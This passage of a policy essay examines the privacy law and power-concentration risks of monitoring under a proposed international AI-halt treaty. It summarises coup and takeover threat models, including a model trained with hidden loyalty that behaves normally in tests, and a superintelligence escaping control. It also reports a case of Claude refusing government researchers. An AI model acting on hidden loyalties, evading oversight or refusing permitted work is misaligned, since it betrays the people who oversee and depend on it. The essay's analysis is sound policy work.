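The most widely accepted rule is Article 17 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 treaty with more than 170 parties. It forbids "arbitrary or unlawful interference" with anyone's privacy, family, home or correspondence. The UN Human Rights Committee, the panel of experts that monitors the covenant, said in Toonen v. Australia (1994) that an interference must be necessary and proportional to its aim. Lawyers usually break the test into four parts:

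1. Legal basis: a published law says when officials may intrude, clearly enough for people to foresee it.
2. Legitimate aim: the intrusion serves a purpose such as national security or public safety.
3. Necessity: no less intrusive measure would achieve the aim.
4. Proportionality: the benefit justifies the harm to the people affected.

This test requires evidence about the particular measure, unlike the moral argument about extinction. A register of every cluster above 16 H100s would probably pass, because it would affect few people and mainly record information about equipment. A law that let officials read every household's electricity use minute by minute would have the same aim, but it would fail on necessity as long as officials could find the same chips through sales records. The MIRI draft's research controls are weakest on legal basis, because officials could quickly redefine prohibited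 research.

Article 4 of the covenant lets a government suspend Article 17 during a proclaimed emergency that threatens the life of the nation, but only as far as the situation strictly requires. This power might cover a week-long search for an escaped model, but it would be a poor basis for a halt lasting decades, because the emergency measures would have become ordinary law.

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights has little force in the two countries that matter most for AI development. The United States ratified it in 1992 but declared that people could not rely on it directly in American courts. China signed it in 1998 but has never ratified it.

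### Safeguards for bulk interception

Communications such as orders for parts or heavy traffic between two warehouses might reveal a hidden AI project. Bulk interception could find these by copying large volumes of messages, most of them from people under no suspicion, and searching the copies. The leading case is Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom, which journalists and campaign groups brought after Edward Snowden's disclosures. In 2021 the European Court of Human Rights accepted that governments may intercept in bulk to protect national security, but held that Britain's system had violated the right to privacy.

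The court divided the process into four stages: collecting the messages, filtering them with search terms, having analysts examine the results, and keeping or sharing what they find. It considered the intrusion greater at each stage, so it required safeguards throughout:

- Someone independent of the government's executive branch approves the interception at the start.
- The application for a warrant describes the types of search term.
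- An official inside the agency approves in advance any search term linked to a particular person.
- Rules limit how long the agency keeps the material and who else may receive it.
- Independent bodies supervise the system and review it afterwards.

Britain failed on the first three. A minister had approved the warrants, for example, though a later British law added approval by a judge.

European governments would have difficulty following the MIRI draft because, before passing on intercepted material, they must make sure that the receiving state has safeguards against abuse. Under the draft, everything would go to the United States and China unfiltered. France could probably share the serial numbers of chips, but sharing a researcher's intercepted emails would be much harder to defend.

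### Foreigners abroad and Section 702

People outside a country usually have the least protection from its intelligence agencies. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights requires each state to protect people "within its territory and subject to its jurisdiction". The American government has long read this as covering only people who meet both conditions, which would exclude a researcher in Hangzhou. The Human Rights Committee disagrees, and in 2014 it told the United States to respect legality, necessity and proportionality wherever the person under surveillance was.

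European courts have moved towards the Committee's view. Germany's Constitutional Court held in 2020 that German intelligence must respect the privacy of foreigners' communications abroad. In Wieder and Guarnieri v. United Kingdom (2023), the European Court of Human Rights let two men, one living in the United States and the other in Germany, complain about British interception because the interception happened in Britain. American constitutional law gives foreigners abroad much less protection. In United States v. Verdugo-Urquidez (1990), the Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches, did not apply when agents searched a Mexican citizen's homes in Mexico.

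Congress built a large programme on that distinction. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) lets agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad without individual warrants and requires American communications companies to help. According to CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring*, a special court approves the categories of intelligence and the procedures, and the agencies then choose the targets. The approved categories are counterterrorism, foreign governments, weapons proliferation and drug trafficking, according to Mondaq's *Congress Again Approaches Deadline For Extending FISA 702 Authorities*. A Chinese government laboratory would fit the foreign governments category. A private start-up in Singapore planning a forbidden training run would not clearly fit any of them, so the agencies might need a new category.

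The programme also collects Americans' messages to its targets. An American engineer's emails to a targeted colleague in Hangzhou could therefore end up in the database without anyone suspecting either of them of a crime. Officials can later search for such messages without a warrant, but in a ruling unsealed in January 2025, a federal trial judge in New York held that these searches generally require one.

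The FBI says more than 99 per cent of its searches follow the rules, but that figure would not count searches that nobody logged. *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, an opinion piece in Homeland Security News Wire, cites an unpublished 2026 ruling in which the court reportedly criticised agencies for using filtering tools to find Americans' messages without logging this as a search. An AI treaty that relied on similar audits would need software that records every query automatically.

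Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026, but collection continues under existing court approvals, which last until 17 March 2027. Shutt's *A US spying law expires amid distrust of Trump moves* reports that Congress let the law lapse after Trump's choice of a temporary intelligence chief disrupted negotiations. Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* reports that the House voted 235 to 191 in April to renew the law until 2029, but the Senate voted 52 to 47 in June against taking up the bill. In November Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat who supports the law's renewal, said it could pass this year only as part of a larger bill. Opponents want a separate vote on requiring warrants.

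### Five kinds of search in the United States

Inside the United States, the Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches. Officials conduct a search when they enter private property to gather information or intrude on privacy that a person can reasonably expect. They usually need a warrant, which a judge issues after seeing evidence that establishes probable cause. The table applies the closest cases to AI, but no court has yet ruled on an effort to find hidden chips.

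| Measure | Closest case | Would officials need a warrant? |
|---|---|---|
| Aerial photographs of a data centre | Dow Chemical (1986) | No |
| Thermal images | Kyllo (2001) | Yes for a home, probably not for an industrial site |
| Detailed electricity data | Naperville (2018) | Probably, if police want it from homes |
| Business inspections and records | Barlow's (1978), Patel (2015) | Usually a warrant for entry, or a chance to object before handing over records |
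| Phone location records | Carpenter (2018), Chatrie (2026) | Yes |

In Dow Chemical Co. v. United States, the Environmental Protection Agency hired a photographer to fly over a 2,000-acre chemical plant after the company refused a second inspection. The Supreme Court held five to four that this was not a search, partly because the open parts of a factory are less private than the land around a home. It added that surveillance using technology the public could not generally obtain, such as satellites, might require a warrant. Anyone can now buy satellite images, so that caution matters less, but it could still apply to the sharper images from a spy satellite.

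In Kyllo v. United States, the Court reached the opposite result because the target was a home. A federal agent suspected Danny Kyllo of growing marijuana under hot lamps and scanned his house from a car with a thermal camera. The Court held five to four that using a device "not in general public use" to learn about the inside of a home is a search. Sixteen H100s draw about 11 kilowatts, roughly as much as seven portable heaters, so someone could run a cluster slightly above the MIRI draft's limit in a garage. Police who drove through a suburb scanning garages for heat would raise the same legal problem as in Kyllo at every house.

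Electricity records fall between these cases. Naperville, Illinois, installed smart meters that recorded each home's use every 15 minutes. In Naperville Smart Meter Awareness v. City of Naperville, a federal appeals court held that collecting the data was a search, because patterns of use reveal what people do indoors. It considered the search reasonable without a warrant because the city wanted to run its grid better, not prosecute anyone. The judges warned that they might decide differently if the city took readings more often or if police could easily see them. Monitoring under an AI treaty could involve both more frequent readings and easy police access. Detecting training from power use needs at least two readings a second, 1,800 times as many as Naperville took. Such a meter would be much easier to defend on a licensed data centre than on every house.

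Businesses have less privacy than homes, but inspectors cannot enter them at will. In Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc., the Supreme Court held that a workplace safety inspector needed a warrant to inspect an Idaho plumbing and electrical firm whose owner had refused entry. To get one, the agency only had to show that it had chosen the firm under a neutral plan, such as a random sample. In City of Los Angeles v. Patel, the Court struck down a law that made hotels show police their guest registers on demand, because it gave hotels no chance to ask a neutral official to review the demand before they faced punishment for refusing.

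The government can inspect businesses in a few closely regulated industries without a warrant. In Patel the Court said it had recognised only four such industries: selling alcohol, dealing in firearms, mining and running car junkyards. A data centre doesn't obviously belong on that list, but Congress could regulate frontier training closely and make inspection a condition of a licence. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission already stations inspectors at every operating nuclear power plant. Licensing would work much less well for clusters just above 16 chips, because their owners might be small firms that never expected to need a licence.

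Compulsory declarations can conflict with the Fifth Amendment, which protects people from having to incriminate themselves. In Haynes v. United States (1968), the Supreme Court overturned a conviction for possessing an unregistered gun because registering it would have exposed the owner to prosecution. Companies don't have this protection, but an individual who already held an illegal cluster might be able to claim it. Congress could avoid the problem by barring the use of a declaration against the person who made it.

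Location records have gained the most protection recently. In Carpenter v. United States, police had obtained 127 days of a robbery suspect's phone records, with 12,898 location points, from his phone company. The Court ruled that they needed a warrant, although older cases had said that people lose their privacy in information they give to a business. On 29 June 2026 the Court went further in Chatrie v. United States. Police investigating a bank robbery had used a geofence warrant, which is a warrant for a company's data on every phone near a place at a given time. ZwillGen's *Supreme Court Holds Geofence Warrants Are Fourth Amendment Searches* (2026) reports that the Court decided six to three that obtaining even two hours of Okello Chatrie's location data from Google was a search. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that people do not give up this privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cellphone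 users do", as quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

Chatrie would apply directly if the FBI wanted to use phone location data to identify everyone who had visited a suspicious warehouse. The FBI would need a warrant, but according to Paul, Weiss, the Court left lower courts to decide whether a geofence warrant can meet the probable cause and particularity requirements. Probable cause could be hard to show if most people near the warehouse were delivery drivers.

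Tracking a chip is less intrusive than tracking a phone, because a chip in a rack doesn't reveal where a person goes. The hidden trackers in export shipments have an older precedent in United States v. Karo (1984). The Court allowed agents to hide a radio beeper in a can of chemicals with the seller's consent, but held that monitoring it inside a private house without a warrant was an unlawful search. The Fourth Amendment restricts only the government, so it doesn't apply when Nvidia tracks its customers' chips by contract. It would apply if a law required Nvidia to collect the data on the government's behalf.

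### Warrants for treaty inspectors

Congress has already set rules for foreign inspectors entering private property. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998, the American government must first ask the owner for consent, which the owner may refuse without giving a reason. If the owner refuses a routine inspection, officials can get an administrative warrant by showing that they chose the site under a reasonable neutral plan, as in Barlow's. For a challenge inspection, they need a criminal search warrant based on probable cause. The president can also refuse an inspection that might threaten national security.

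The same arrangement would work for routine visits under an AI treaty but would be harder to apply to the MIRI draft's challenge inspections. A judge can issue a warrant within the draft's 24-hour deadline, but someone would have to swear to evidence of a crime at the specific site. If the tip came from Chinese intelligence, American prosecutors might not know the source well enough to vouch for it. The draft's presumption that unauthorised training is aimed at superintelligence would not help, since officials would still need evidence that the training was happening.

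Congress would also have to make training above the limit a crime before officials could use a criminal warrant to look for it. The 1998 law included penalties for the same reason. An American president who signed the MIRI draft before Congress passed such a law could therefore promise inspections that domestic law did not allow.

### Moving private chips

The MIRI draft would require owners to move larger clusters into monitored buildings. The Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay fair compensation when it takes private property for public use. In Horne v. Department of Agriculture (2015), the Supreme Court held that officials could not make raisin growers hand over part of their crop without full payment, even though the growers kept a share of any proceeds. By the same reasoning, a government that took custody of someone's chips would probably owe compensation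 even if the owner could still use them remotely.

A law that only forbade running large clusters outside licensed buildings would be easier to defend in court, because the owner could choose a licensed building, sell the chips or split them into smaller sets. The Court has allowed governments to ban harmful uses of property without compensation since Mugler v. Kansas (1887), which upheld a ban on alcohol that cost a brewer most of the value of his brewery.

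Paying owners for their chips might still be the better policy. At the MIRI draft's 2025 price of about $31,000 per H100, buying 100,000 chips from small owners would cost about $3.1 billion. That is small compared with what technology companies spend on data centres, and owners who expected a fair price would have less reason to hide their chips.

Permanent inspectors could also lead to a claim under the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay for property it takes. In Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid (2021), the Supreme Court held that California had taken farmers' property by letting union organisers onto farms for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year. The Court made an exception for inspections that a government reasonably requires as a condition of a licence. Licensing would reduce the legal risk under both the Fourth and Fifth Amendments, provided the conditions were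 closely related to the danger.

### What AI changes

Most of these rules restrict how the government gets information, and place far fewer limits on what it may do with information it already holds. This gap mattered less when nobody could read all of that information. Suppose an agency had 7,500 words of records on each of 340 million Americans. At half an hour per file, reading them would take 170 million hours, a year's work for about 85,000 analysts. The same files would come to about 3.4 trillion tokens, the word fragments AI companies bill by. At $1 per million tokens, an AI model could read them all for $3.4 million.

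American agencies could easily get some of the data by buying it. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) says the government can buy, without a warrant, records of people's movements, web browsing and associations, and that AI can assemble this "scattered, individually innocuous data" into a picture of anyone's life. Brookings' *How AI can enable public surveillance* (2025) points out that the United States has no national privacy law that would stop this. In 2024 the House passed a bill to ban many such purchases, but the Senate never voted on it.

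An agency looking for hidden clusters could combine phone locations, job histories, card payments and power bills, then use a model to rank every adult by how suspicious they appear. Each source might be lawful by itself. Because hidden clusters are rare, most people on the list would be innocent, but an official might still use it to decide whose tax returns or travel to examine. Schneier on Security's *AI Surveillance Is Being Supercharged* warns that automating work that once required human analysts could make people afraid to dissent or experiment. The likely effect on AI researchers is narrower. They would have reason to avoid reading about restricted methods, because a model might count it as a sign of guilt.

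Courts have begun to consider what pieces of data reveal when combined. Baltimore hired a company to photograph most of the city from planes once a second during daylight. Each person appeared as little more than a dot, but in 2021 a federal appeals court held eight to seven that this was a search, because police could keep the pictures and work out where people had been. A single aerial photograph like those in Dow Chemical would have been lawful. The vote was narrow, so this reasoning remains uncertain, and no Supreme Court decision applies it to data that an agency has bought.

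The European safeguards also assume that a human reads the results. Under Big Brother Watch, the intrusion is greatest when an analyst examines somebody's messages. It would be sensible to treat a model's reading as examination too, because the person affected can lose a job or a visa as a result. Otherwise, a government could have a model read every message, show an analyst only ten, and argue that nobody has examined the rest.

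A workable rule would require a warrant before an agency used AI to search bulk data for a particular person, and would limit wider searches to a stated purpose, such as finding chips. More than two dozen American groups made a related case in a November 2026 letter, described in Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public*. They want warrants for Americans' messages in the Section 702 database and an end to data purchases that avoid the Fourth Amendment, partly because AI has made it cheap to analyze such data.

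### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

This gap in the law became part of a public contract dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic. In late 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the arguments. Anthropic said AI made possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called the concerns understandable but said that other suppliers would never hold a veto over his department.

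Both positions have some merit. An elected government has a better claim than a software company to decide how the armed forces act. But a promise to act lawfully gives little protection where almost no law applies. Anthropic's restrictions were also weaker than they sound because they existed only in the contract. The company could not see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means of stopping it.

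On 27 February 2026 Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that the company was a "supply chain risk". The Pentagon then made formal findings under two laws. Anthropic challenged both findings, and the courts reached opposite results.

| | California trial court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit appeals court, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | A military procurement law on sabotage by an adversary | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, which covers risks from "any person" |
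| Did the law require hostile intent? | Yes, and the record showed none | No |
| Why the government acted | To punish Anthropic for its criticism, in breach of the First Amendment | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Result | Anthropic won on most claims | The government won, two to one |

The appeals court thought it reasonable to fear that Claude might refuse a task during a military operation and cost lives, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Some of the court's evidence was weak. It relied on an incident in which Claude had refused to answer government researchers, but the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that the researchers had been using the ordinary commercial version and that Anthropic had worked to fix the problem. The dissenting judge would have required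 malicious intent under this law too.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). For now, the California ruling blocks one designation, and the Pentagon can enforce the other.

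Neither court decided whether the government may use AI to analyse bulk data about Americans. They ruled on procurement, free speech and fair procedure. A supplier's refusal may delay such surveillance, but the government can use another supplier. Congress would have to write limits into law to keep AI enforcement from becoming a search of everyone's records.

### How Chinese law differs

China's constitution protects the privacy of correspondence but lets police and prosecutors inspect it for state security or criminal investigations. Courts cannot strike down a law as unconstitutional, and police generally approve their own searches and electronic surveillance instead of asking a judge. A 2017 law requires citizens and organisations to assist intelligence work. China's detailed data protection law applies to government bodies as well as companies, but its exceptions for official secrecy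 leave people little chance to challenge an intelligence agency.

The Chinese government could therefore search homes, read power data and move private chips with far fewer legal delays than the American government. Foreign inspectors would have more difficulty. A 2021 law forbids organisations to give data stored in China to foreign judicial or law-enforcement bodies without official approval, and an engineer who answered an inspector's questions could be prosecuted under China's secrecy and counter-espionage laws. An American company could delay an inspection by demanding a warrant, whereas inspectors in China would depend mainly on the government's continued permission. A treaty would therefore need Chinese legislation to protect people who cooperated with inspectors.

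## Concentration of power in those who do the monitoring

Constitutions limit what governments may do to the people they rule, but nothing comparable limits an international body that monitors AI. Concentration of power means that a few people can decide for many others without needing their agreement or fearing removal. Monitoring could lead to it in three ways:

- A monitoring body could exceed its task. Inspectors who began by counting chips might end up deciding which scientists deserve computing time.
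- A state or company could use the rules to keep its lead. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that a leader could shape national and international regulation to make a temporary advantage permanent.
- A government could turn the tools on its own people. A register of AI researchers, with their employers and foreign trips, would help the police find forbidden research. It would also help them put pressure on scientists who criticised the government.

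A safeguard against one of these dangers may do nothing about another. American and Chinese officials who distrust each other would probably stop either country from using a shared inspectorate against the other, but neither country has much reason to protect the other's dissidents.

### Who decides in the MIRI draft

The MIRI draft gives nearly every important decision to the United States and China. Its Executive Council consists "initially and perhaps ultimately" of those two countries, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026). Scher and colleagues say they modelled the Council on the board that governs nuclear inspections, but that board has 35 members and can decide by majority.

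| Decision | Who makes it | What another member could do |
|---|---|---|
| Amending the treaty | The Council, by consensus | Suggest amendments, which the Council may ignore |
| Changing the training limits for up to 30 days | The Director-General | Complain to the Council |
| Approving a monitored training run | American and Chinese inspectors at the site | Change the run to satisfy them |
| Allowing a sale of chipmaking equipment | The Council, by consensus | Ask for approval |
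| Capping the world's yearly production of AI chips | The Council, by consensus | Complain to the Council |
| Finding that a member broke the treaty | The Council, by consensus | Explain itself |

Other members would have some influence. Each would send a representative to the division that classifies research, and the Council could invite some of them to its debates. All could attend a review conference every three years, but the draft gives the conference no power to decide anything.

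Under the MIRI draft agreement, amendments would take effect as soon as the Council agreed on them, with no vote or ratification by anyone else. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is much harder to change. An amendment needs the support of a majority of its members, including all five recognised nuclear powers, and then binds only the countries that ratify it. The treaty has never been amended, and being that hard to change would be a serious handicap for rules about AI. But the MIRI procedure means that a country could join an agreement about training limits and later be bound by rules its parliament had never seen.

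Leaving would be expensive, because a departing member must give up its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment. For the Netherlands, that would include lithography machines made by ASML, its most valuable company. The draft would put surrendered equipment under "Executive Council-approved control", which could mean American or Chinese control. After leaving, the country would need the coalition's permission to buy even the processors used in phones and laptops, because the export rules cover any chip made with 28-nanometre technology or better.

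The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* argues that people harmed by a world government could not escape it by moving elsewhere. The MIRI draft would not create a world government, but its members would face a milder form of the same problem, because they could not block an amendment and would lose an industry if they left.

The limits would also preserve the current ranking of AI powers. By mid-2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above the draft's main limit. The models' owners could keep using them, while an Indian company that trained its first model of that size would break the treaty. The Non-Proliferation Treaty similarly let the five countries that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 keep their weapons. In return, they promised to work towards disarmament, but all five still have nuclear weapons more than half a century later.

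Under the consensus rule, neither the United States nor China could use the coalition against the other. The rule protects third countries only when the two powers disagree, and they might easily agree to keep everyone else behind in AI.

### No appeal for individuals or smaller states

The full text gives individuals and companies no appeal against the coalition's decisions. If a hospital in São Paulo wanted to train a diagnostic model with 10^23 FLOP and the Chinese inspector refused permission, the draft would not require the inspector to give a reason. The hospital could ask the Technical Body to clarify its rules or grant an exemption, but China could veto the exemption. The Brazilian government could complain to the Council, but the Council cannot pass anything without China's consent.

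A member may complain about another, including for misusing force, but the Council decides the matter if the accused member's explanation is unsatisfactory. Scher and colleagues mention the International Court of Justice only in their notes, where they say that the Chemical Weapons Convention encourages its members to take disputes there. The clearest protection for individuals covers whistleblowers, but the Council would also judge whether a government had mistreated them.

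The Director-General answers only to the Council. The United States and China would both have to agree to remove a Director-General, so China could keep one who consistently favoured it in office until the end of the term, though the United States could still veto individual decisions. The Director-General may also create and disband the body's technical divisions, which in the draft include the legal and compliance division.

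### How a tyranny could last

In *The totalitarian threat*, the economist Bryan Caplan (2008) considers whether a totalitarian government, one that tries to control almost every part of life, could rule the world indefinitely. Past examples didn't last. Nazi Germany lost a war. The Soviet Union and China became less repressive after Stalin and Mao died and less zealous leaders replaced them.

Caplan concludes that succession is the weak point of totalitarian regimes. A regime that wants to last must choose successors who believe in it, and contact with freer and richer countries undermines that belief. But a regime that cuts off contact falls behind its rivals in technology and military strength. In a 2005 summary on Econlib, he calls this the totalitarian dilemma and says the great political danger is movement towards world government, because a government with no rivals could isolate itself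 safely.

In the chapter, which Econlib (2008) quotes, Caplan estimates a 5 per cent chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within the next thousand years and last at least another thousand. He lowers that to 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries does not fall, and raises it to 25 per cent if only one country remains. He admits that these are guesses. He also thinks that turning to world government to prevent other catastrophes could lead to a worse one.

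North Korea complicates this argument. It has passed power from father to son twice while sharing a border with a much richer democracy, so outside rivals do not always weaken a dynasty. Its economy has fallen far behind South Korea's, as Caplan would predict, but nuclear weapons have helped the regime survive.

*Stable totalitarianism*, a career-advice overview, rates the problem somewhat below the most urgent ones because several unlikely things would all have to happen. A regime would first have to dominate much of the world, by conquest or by taking over a great power or a world government, and then entrench itself. If there were three such steps, each with a one-in-five chance, the chance of all three happening would be 0.8 per cent. A monitoring coalition could make the first step easier by building worldwide institutions that a later regime could capture. If that doubled the chance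 of the first step alone, the total would rise to 1.6 per cent.

AI could also help a dictator with succession. People who carry out a dictator's orders change their minds and die, but copies of an AI system could follow the same instructions for as long as somebody kept the computers running. A halt would delay the more capable systems that this would require, which is a point in MIRI's favour.

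### AI-enabled coups

On 9 October 1989 about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, in East Germany, and the security forces did not shoot. The Berlin Wall opened a month later. According to *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), rulers have had to worry about such moments because they cannot harm the families and neighbours of their own police too badly, and because soldiers may refuse an order. Automated surveillance and weapons would weaken both restraints. The East German secret police employed about 91,000 people to watch a population of 16 million, or about one for every 180 citizens. A government that used AI for the same work would depend on far fewer people who might refuse.

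Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, identify three features of advanced AI that could let a very small group seize a country:

- Loyalty to one person: a head of state or a company's chief executive replaces officials, soldiers or engineers with AI systems that obey only the person at the top.
- Hidden loyalty: a developer trains a model to serve a secret master while behaving normally in tests. The army or a ministry then adopts it, and the model helps that master at the decisive moment.
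- Exclusive access: a small group has a much more capable model than anyone else, and uses it to plan strategy, break into computers or design weapons before others can respond.

None of these needs a worldwide monitoring system. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes a scenario in which a company executive and a few trusted researchers get unrestricted use of their company's next model and gradually turn it to their own ends without the public's knowledge.

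A monitor with exclusive access to advanced AI would be more dangerous than a company with the same access, because a company has to fear that a rival will catch up, while the monitor could forbid anyone to try. The monitor would know where every large data centre was and how its owners protected it, and could use its model to search those records for weaknesses. It could disable a competitor's chips and call this enforcement. Outsiders would struggle to check its evidence if they had no model capable of analysing it.

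At first, the MIRI draft would not create such a monitor, because its training limit is well below the level of the models that companies already have. Several clauses could change that. The Technical Body may demand a copy of any model trained under its supervision. It may also permit training above the limit for work that the Director-General considers safe. One possible condition for lifting the restrictions is a "globally-monitored AI development project". That project might for a time be the only legal source of more advanced AI, which would give whoever supervised it nearly exclusive access.

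The draft is also inconsistent about who would receive the models. Under Article XIII, members will not get access to models they did not train unless the owner agrees, but the duty in Article X to pass everything to Washington and Beijing has no exception for model weights. A negotiator who feared a coup would want Article X to exempt the weights.

### MIRI's reply

Scher and colleagues accept that governments could misuse parts of their agreement, but think the current race carries "far greater authoritarianism risk". If a company built a superintelligence that followed instructions, one to ten people might control the most powerful technology in history. A halt would give governments time to decide who should control such a system before it existed.

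This is a strong reply to anyone who treats the present situation as safe. The figure of one to ten people is a guess, but a plausible one for a private company whose founders hold most of the votes. If a government took over the project, more people would be involved, although they might all answer to one president.

A few people could rule through a superintelligence only if it obeyed them, and MIRI expects that nobody will know how to make it obey. MIRI therefore cannot add the full danger of tyranny to the danger of extinction. If superintelligence arrived and had a 90 per cent chance of escaping control, the chance that its owners would use it to become dictators would be at most 10 per cent. Weaker AI poses a separate risk, since a model could help with a coup long before it was superintelligent.

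MIRI's comparison also leaves out milder policies. Requiring companies to log every use of their most advanced models and share access with outside auditors would make a secret coup harder without requiring an international authority over chips. These rules would do less to prevent an uncontrollable superintelligence, so they will not satisfy people who fear extinction most.

### A break-even comparison

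A simple calculation with invented numbers illustrates how much added risk of tyranny might be worth accepting. Suppose that AI has a 10 per cent chance of causing human extinction without monitoring and a 5 per cent chance with it, and that permanent tyranny would be half as bad as extinction. Monitoring then removes five percentage points of extinction risk. Because tyranny is half as bad, monitoring breaks even if it adds ten percentage points of tyranny risk.

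The race may carry a risk of tyranny too. If monitoring reduces that risk, the reduction counts in its favour:

break-even point = (extinction risk removed ÷ badness of tyranny) + tyranny risk removed from the race

The table gives all risks in percentage points and counts extinction as 1 on the scale of badness.

| Assumption | Extinction risk removed | Badness of tyranny | Tyranny risk removed from the race | Break-even point |
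|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 5 | 0.5 | 0 | 10 |
| Tyranny is as bad as extinction | 5 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Milder measures would remove four of the five points anyway | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 2 |
| Monitoring also prevents some coups by AI developers | 5 | 0.5 | 6 | 16 |
| Monitoring drives the race into secret military projects | 5 | 0.5 | −3 | 7 |

The comparison with milder measures makes the biggest difference, because it leaves more intrusive monitoring worth only two points of added tyranny risk.

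The two dangers also overlap. A commenter on the *AI-enabled coups* paper argues that anyone who used AI to seize power would have to trust it with that power, so an AI with its own goals could easily take over. If one coup in five ended that way and led to extinction, the average coup would be 0.6 times as bad as extinction instead of 0.5, and the break-even point in the starting case would fall from 10 to about 8.

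On Caplan's figures, a single world government would fail every version of this test, since going from a world where the number of countries never falls to a world with one country adds about 25 points. A treaty that left nearly 200 governments in place would add much less, but nobody can say how much less, so the calculation cannot settle the question. It does show that supporters and opponents who agree about the danger of AI may still disagree because they expect different things from the governments in charge.

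### Narrow mandates and expiry dates

Scher and colleagues suggest multilateral controls, narrow authority and transparency as safeguards against domestic abuse. They do not work these out in detail, and when they published the draft they said they planned to write more about the authoritarianism it might enable.

A narrow mandate should stop officials from using their powers for purposes nobody approved. After terrorists killed 130 people in Paris in November 2015, France declared a state of emergency. Within weeks, officials used it to put 24 climate activists under house arrest before a UN conference. The activists had no connection with the attacks, but the emergency law let officials confine anyone whose behaviour they considered a threat to public order.

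The MIRI draft's mandate is broader than its purpose. It lets officials redefine restricted research, and Scher and colleagues concede that its definition of AI may be too broad, since it might cover a spellchecker. The draft would be better if it let officials tighten an existing numerical limit in an emergency but required national governments to ratify any new subject of control.

Expiry dates force governments to justify a power again. In the United States, intelligence agencies used a section of the Patriot Act to collect records of nearly all Americans' phone calls. Edward Snowden revealed the collection in 2013, an appeals court ruled it unlawful in May 2015, and the section expired on 1 June. Congress revived the section a day later but banned bulk collection. The deadline worked because the public knew about the programme and members of Congress were free to vote against it.

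Neither condition held in Nazi Germany. The Enabling Act of March 1933, which let Hitler's government make laws without parliament, had a four-year limit. By 1937 parliament contained only Nazis and their guests, and it renewed the act twice. Hitler extended it himself in 1943.

Renewal can also become a habit in a democracy. An American national emergency lapses unless the president renews it each year, and the one that Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in 1979 was still in force in 2025. *Autocratization by Decree* (2021), by Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney, covers 60 democracies between 1974 and 2016 and finds that democracy was 75 per cent more likely to decline under a state of emergency. Some of those countries were probably in trouble already, so the emergencies may not have caused all of the decline.

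The MIRI draft has no expiry date, and because the Council acts by consensus, either power could refuse to relax the limits even if most scientists came to think more advanced AI was safe. If the treaty did expire, one power could end the halt by refusing to renew it. It would be better to keep the limits permanent but let the most intrusive measures, such as interviews with researchers, lapse unless a majority of members voted to continue them.

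### Separating monitoring from enforcement

If the same people collect the evidence, judge it and carry out the punishment, no one else can correct their mistakes. The IAEA, the nuclear inspection agency founded in 1957, has the longest record of keeping these jobs separate. Its inspectors monitor more than 700 declared nuclear sites with over 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. Its board can find that a country has broken its inspection agreement and report the violation to the UN Security Council, but the agency has no troops and can impose no sanctions beyond withdrawing its own help.

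This separation gave the agency some independence from its most powerful member. In March 2003 its director, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that documents about Iraqi purchases of uranium from Niger were forgeries, and that inspectors had found no sign of a revived nuclear weapons programme. He was right about the weapons, but the United States and Britain still invaded Iraq two weeks later. The Washington Post reported in 2004 that American officials had listened to his phone calls while looking for grounds to remove him. They failed to remove him, partly because most of the board supported him.

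Under the MIRI draft, the United States could have blocked his reappointment with its veto alone. The Council would also approve inspections, judge violations, recommend force, review the use of force and rewrite the treaty. Any serious separation of powers would take at least one of those jobs away from the Council, and judging violations is the obvious one to move.

An advantage of the IAEA's majority voting is that no single country can block a finding. Its board found Iran in breach in June 2025 by 19 votes to three, with China and Russia against. But majorities can be inconsistent. In 2004 South Korea admitted that its scientists had secretly enriched uranium and separated plutonium, and the board expressed serious concern without reporting it to the Security Council. Two years later it reported Iran to the Council. South Korea had cooperated quickly and the amounts were tiny, but it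 was also an American ally.

In nearly 70 years, the IAEA has not come close to becoming a tyranny. This is reassuring evidence about inspectors who count things and write reports. It is much weaker evidence about a body that could switch off other people's computers or that had the world's most capable AI, because the IAEA has never controlled a nuclear weapon.

### Shared shutdown keys

The MIRI draft allows chips to have features that would let the Council disable the chips remotely if inspectors could not verify how a site was using them. Anyone who could do this without another person's approval would have enormous power over a country whose banks, hospitals and government offices ran on AI.

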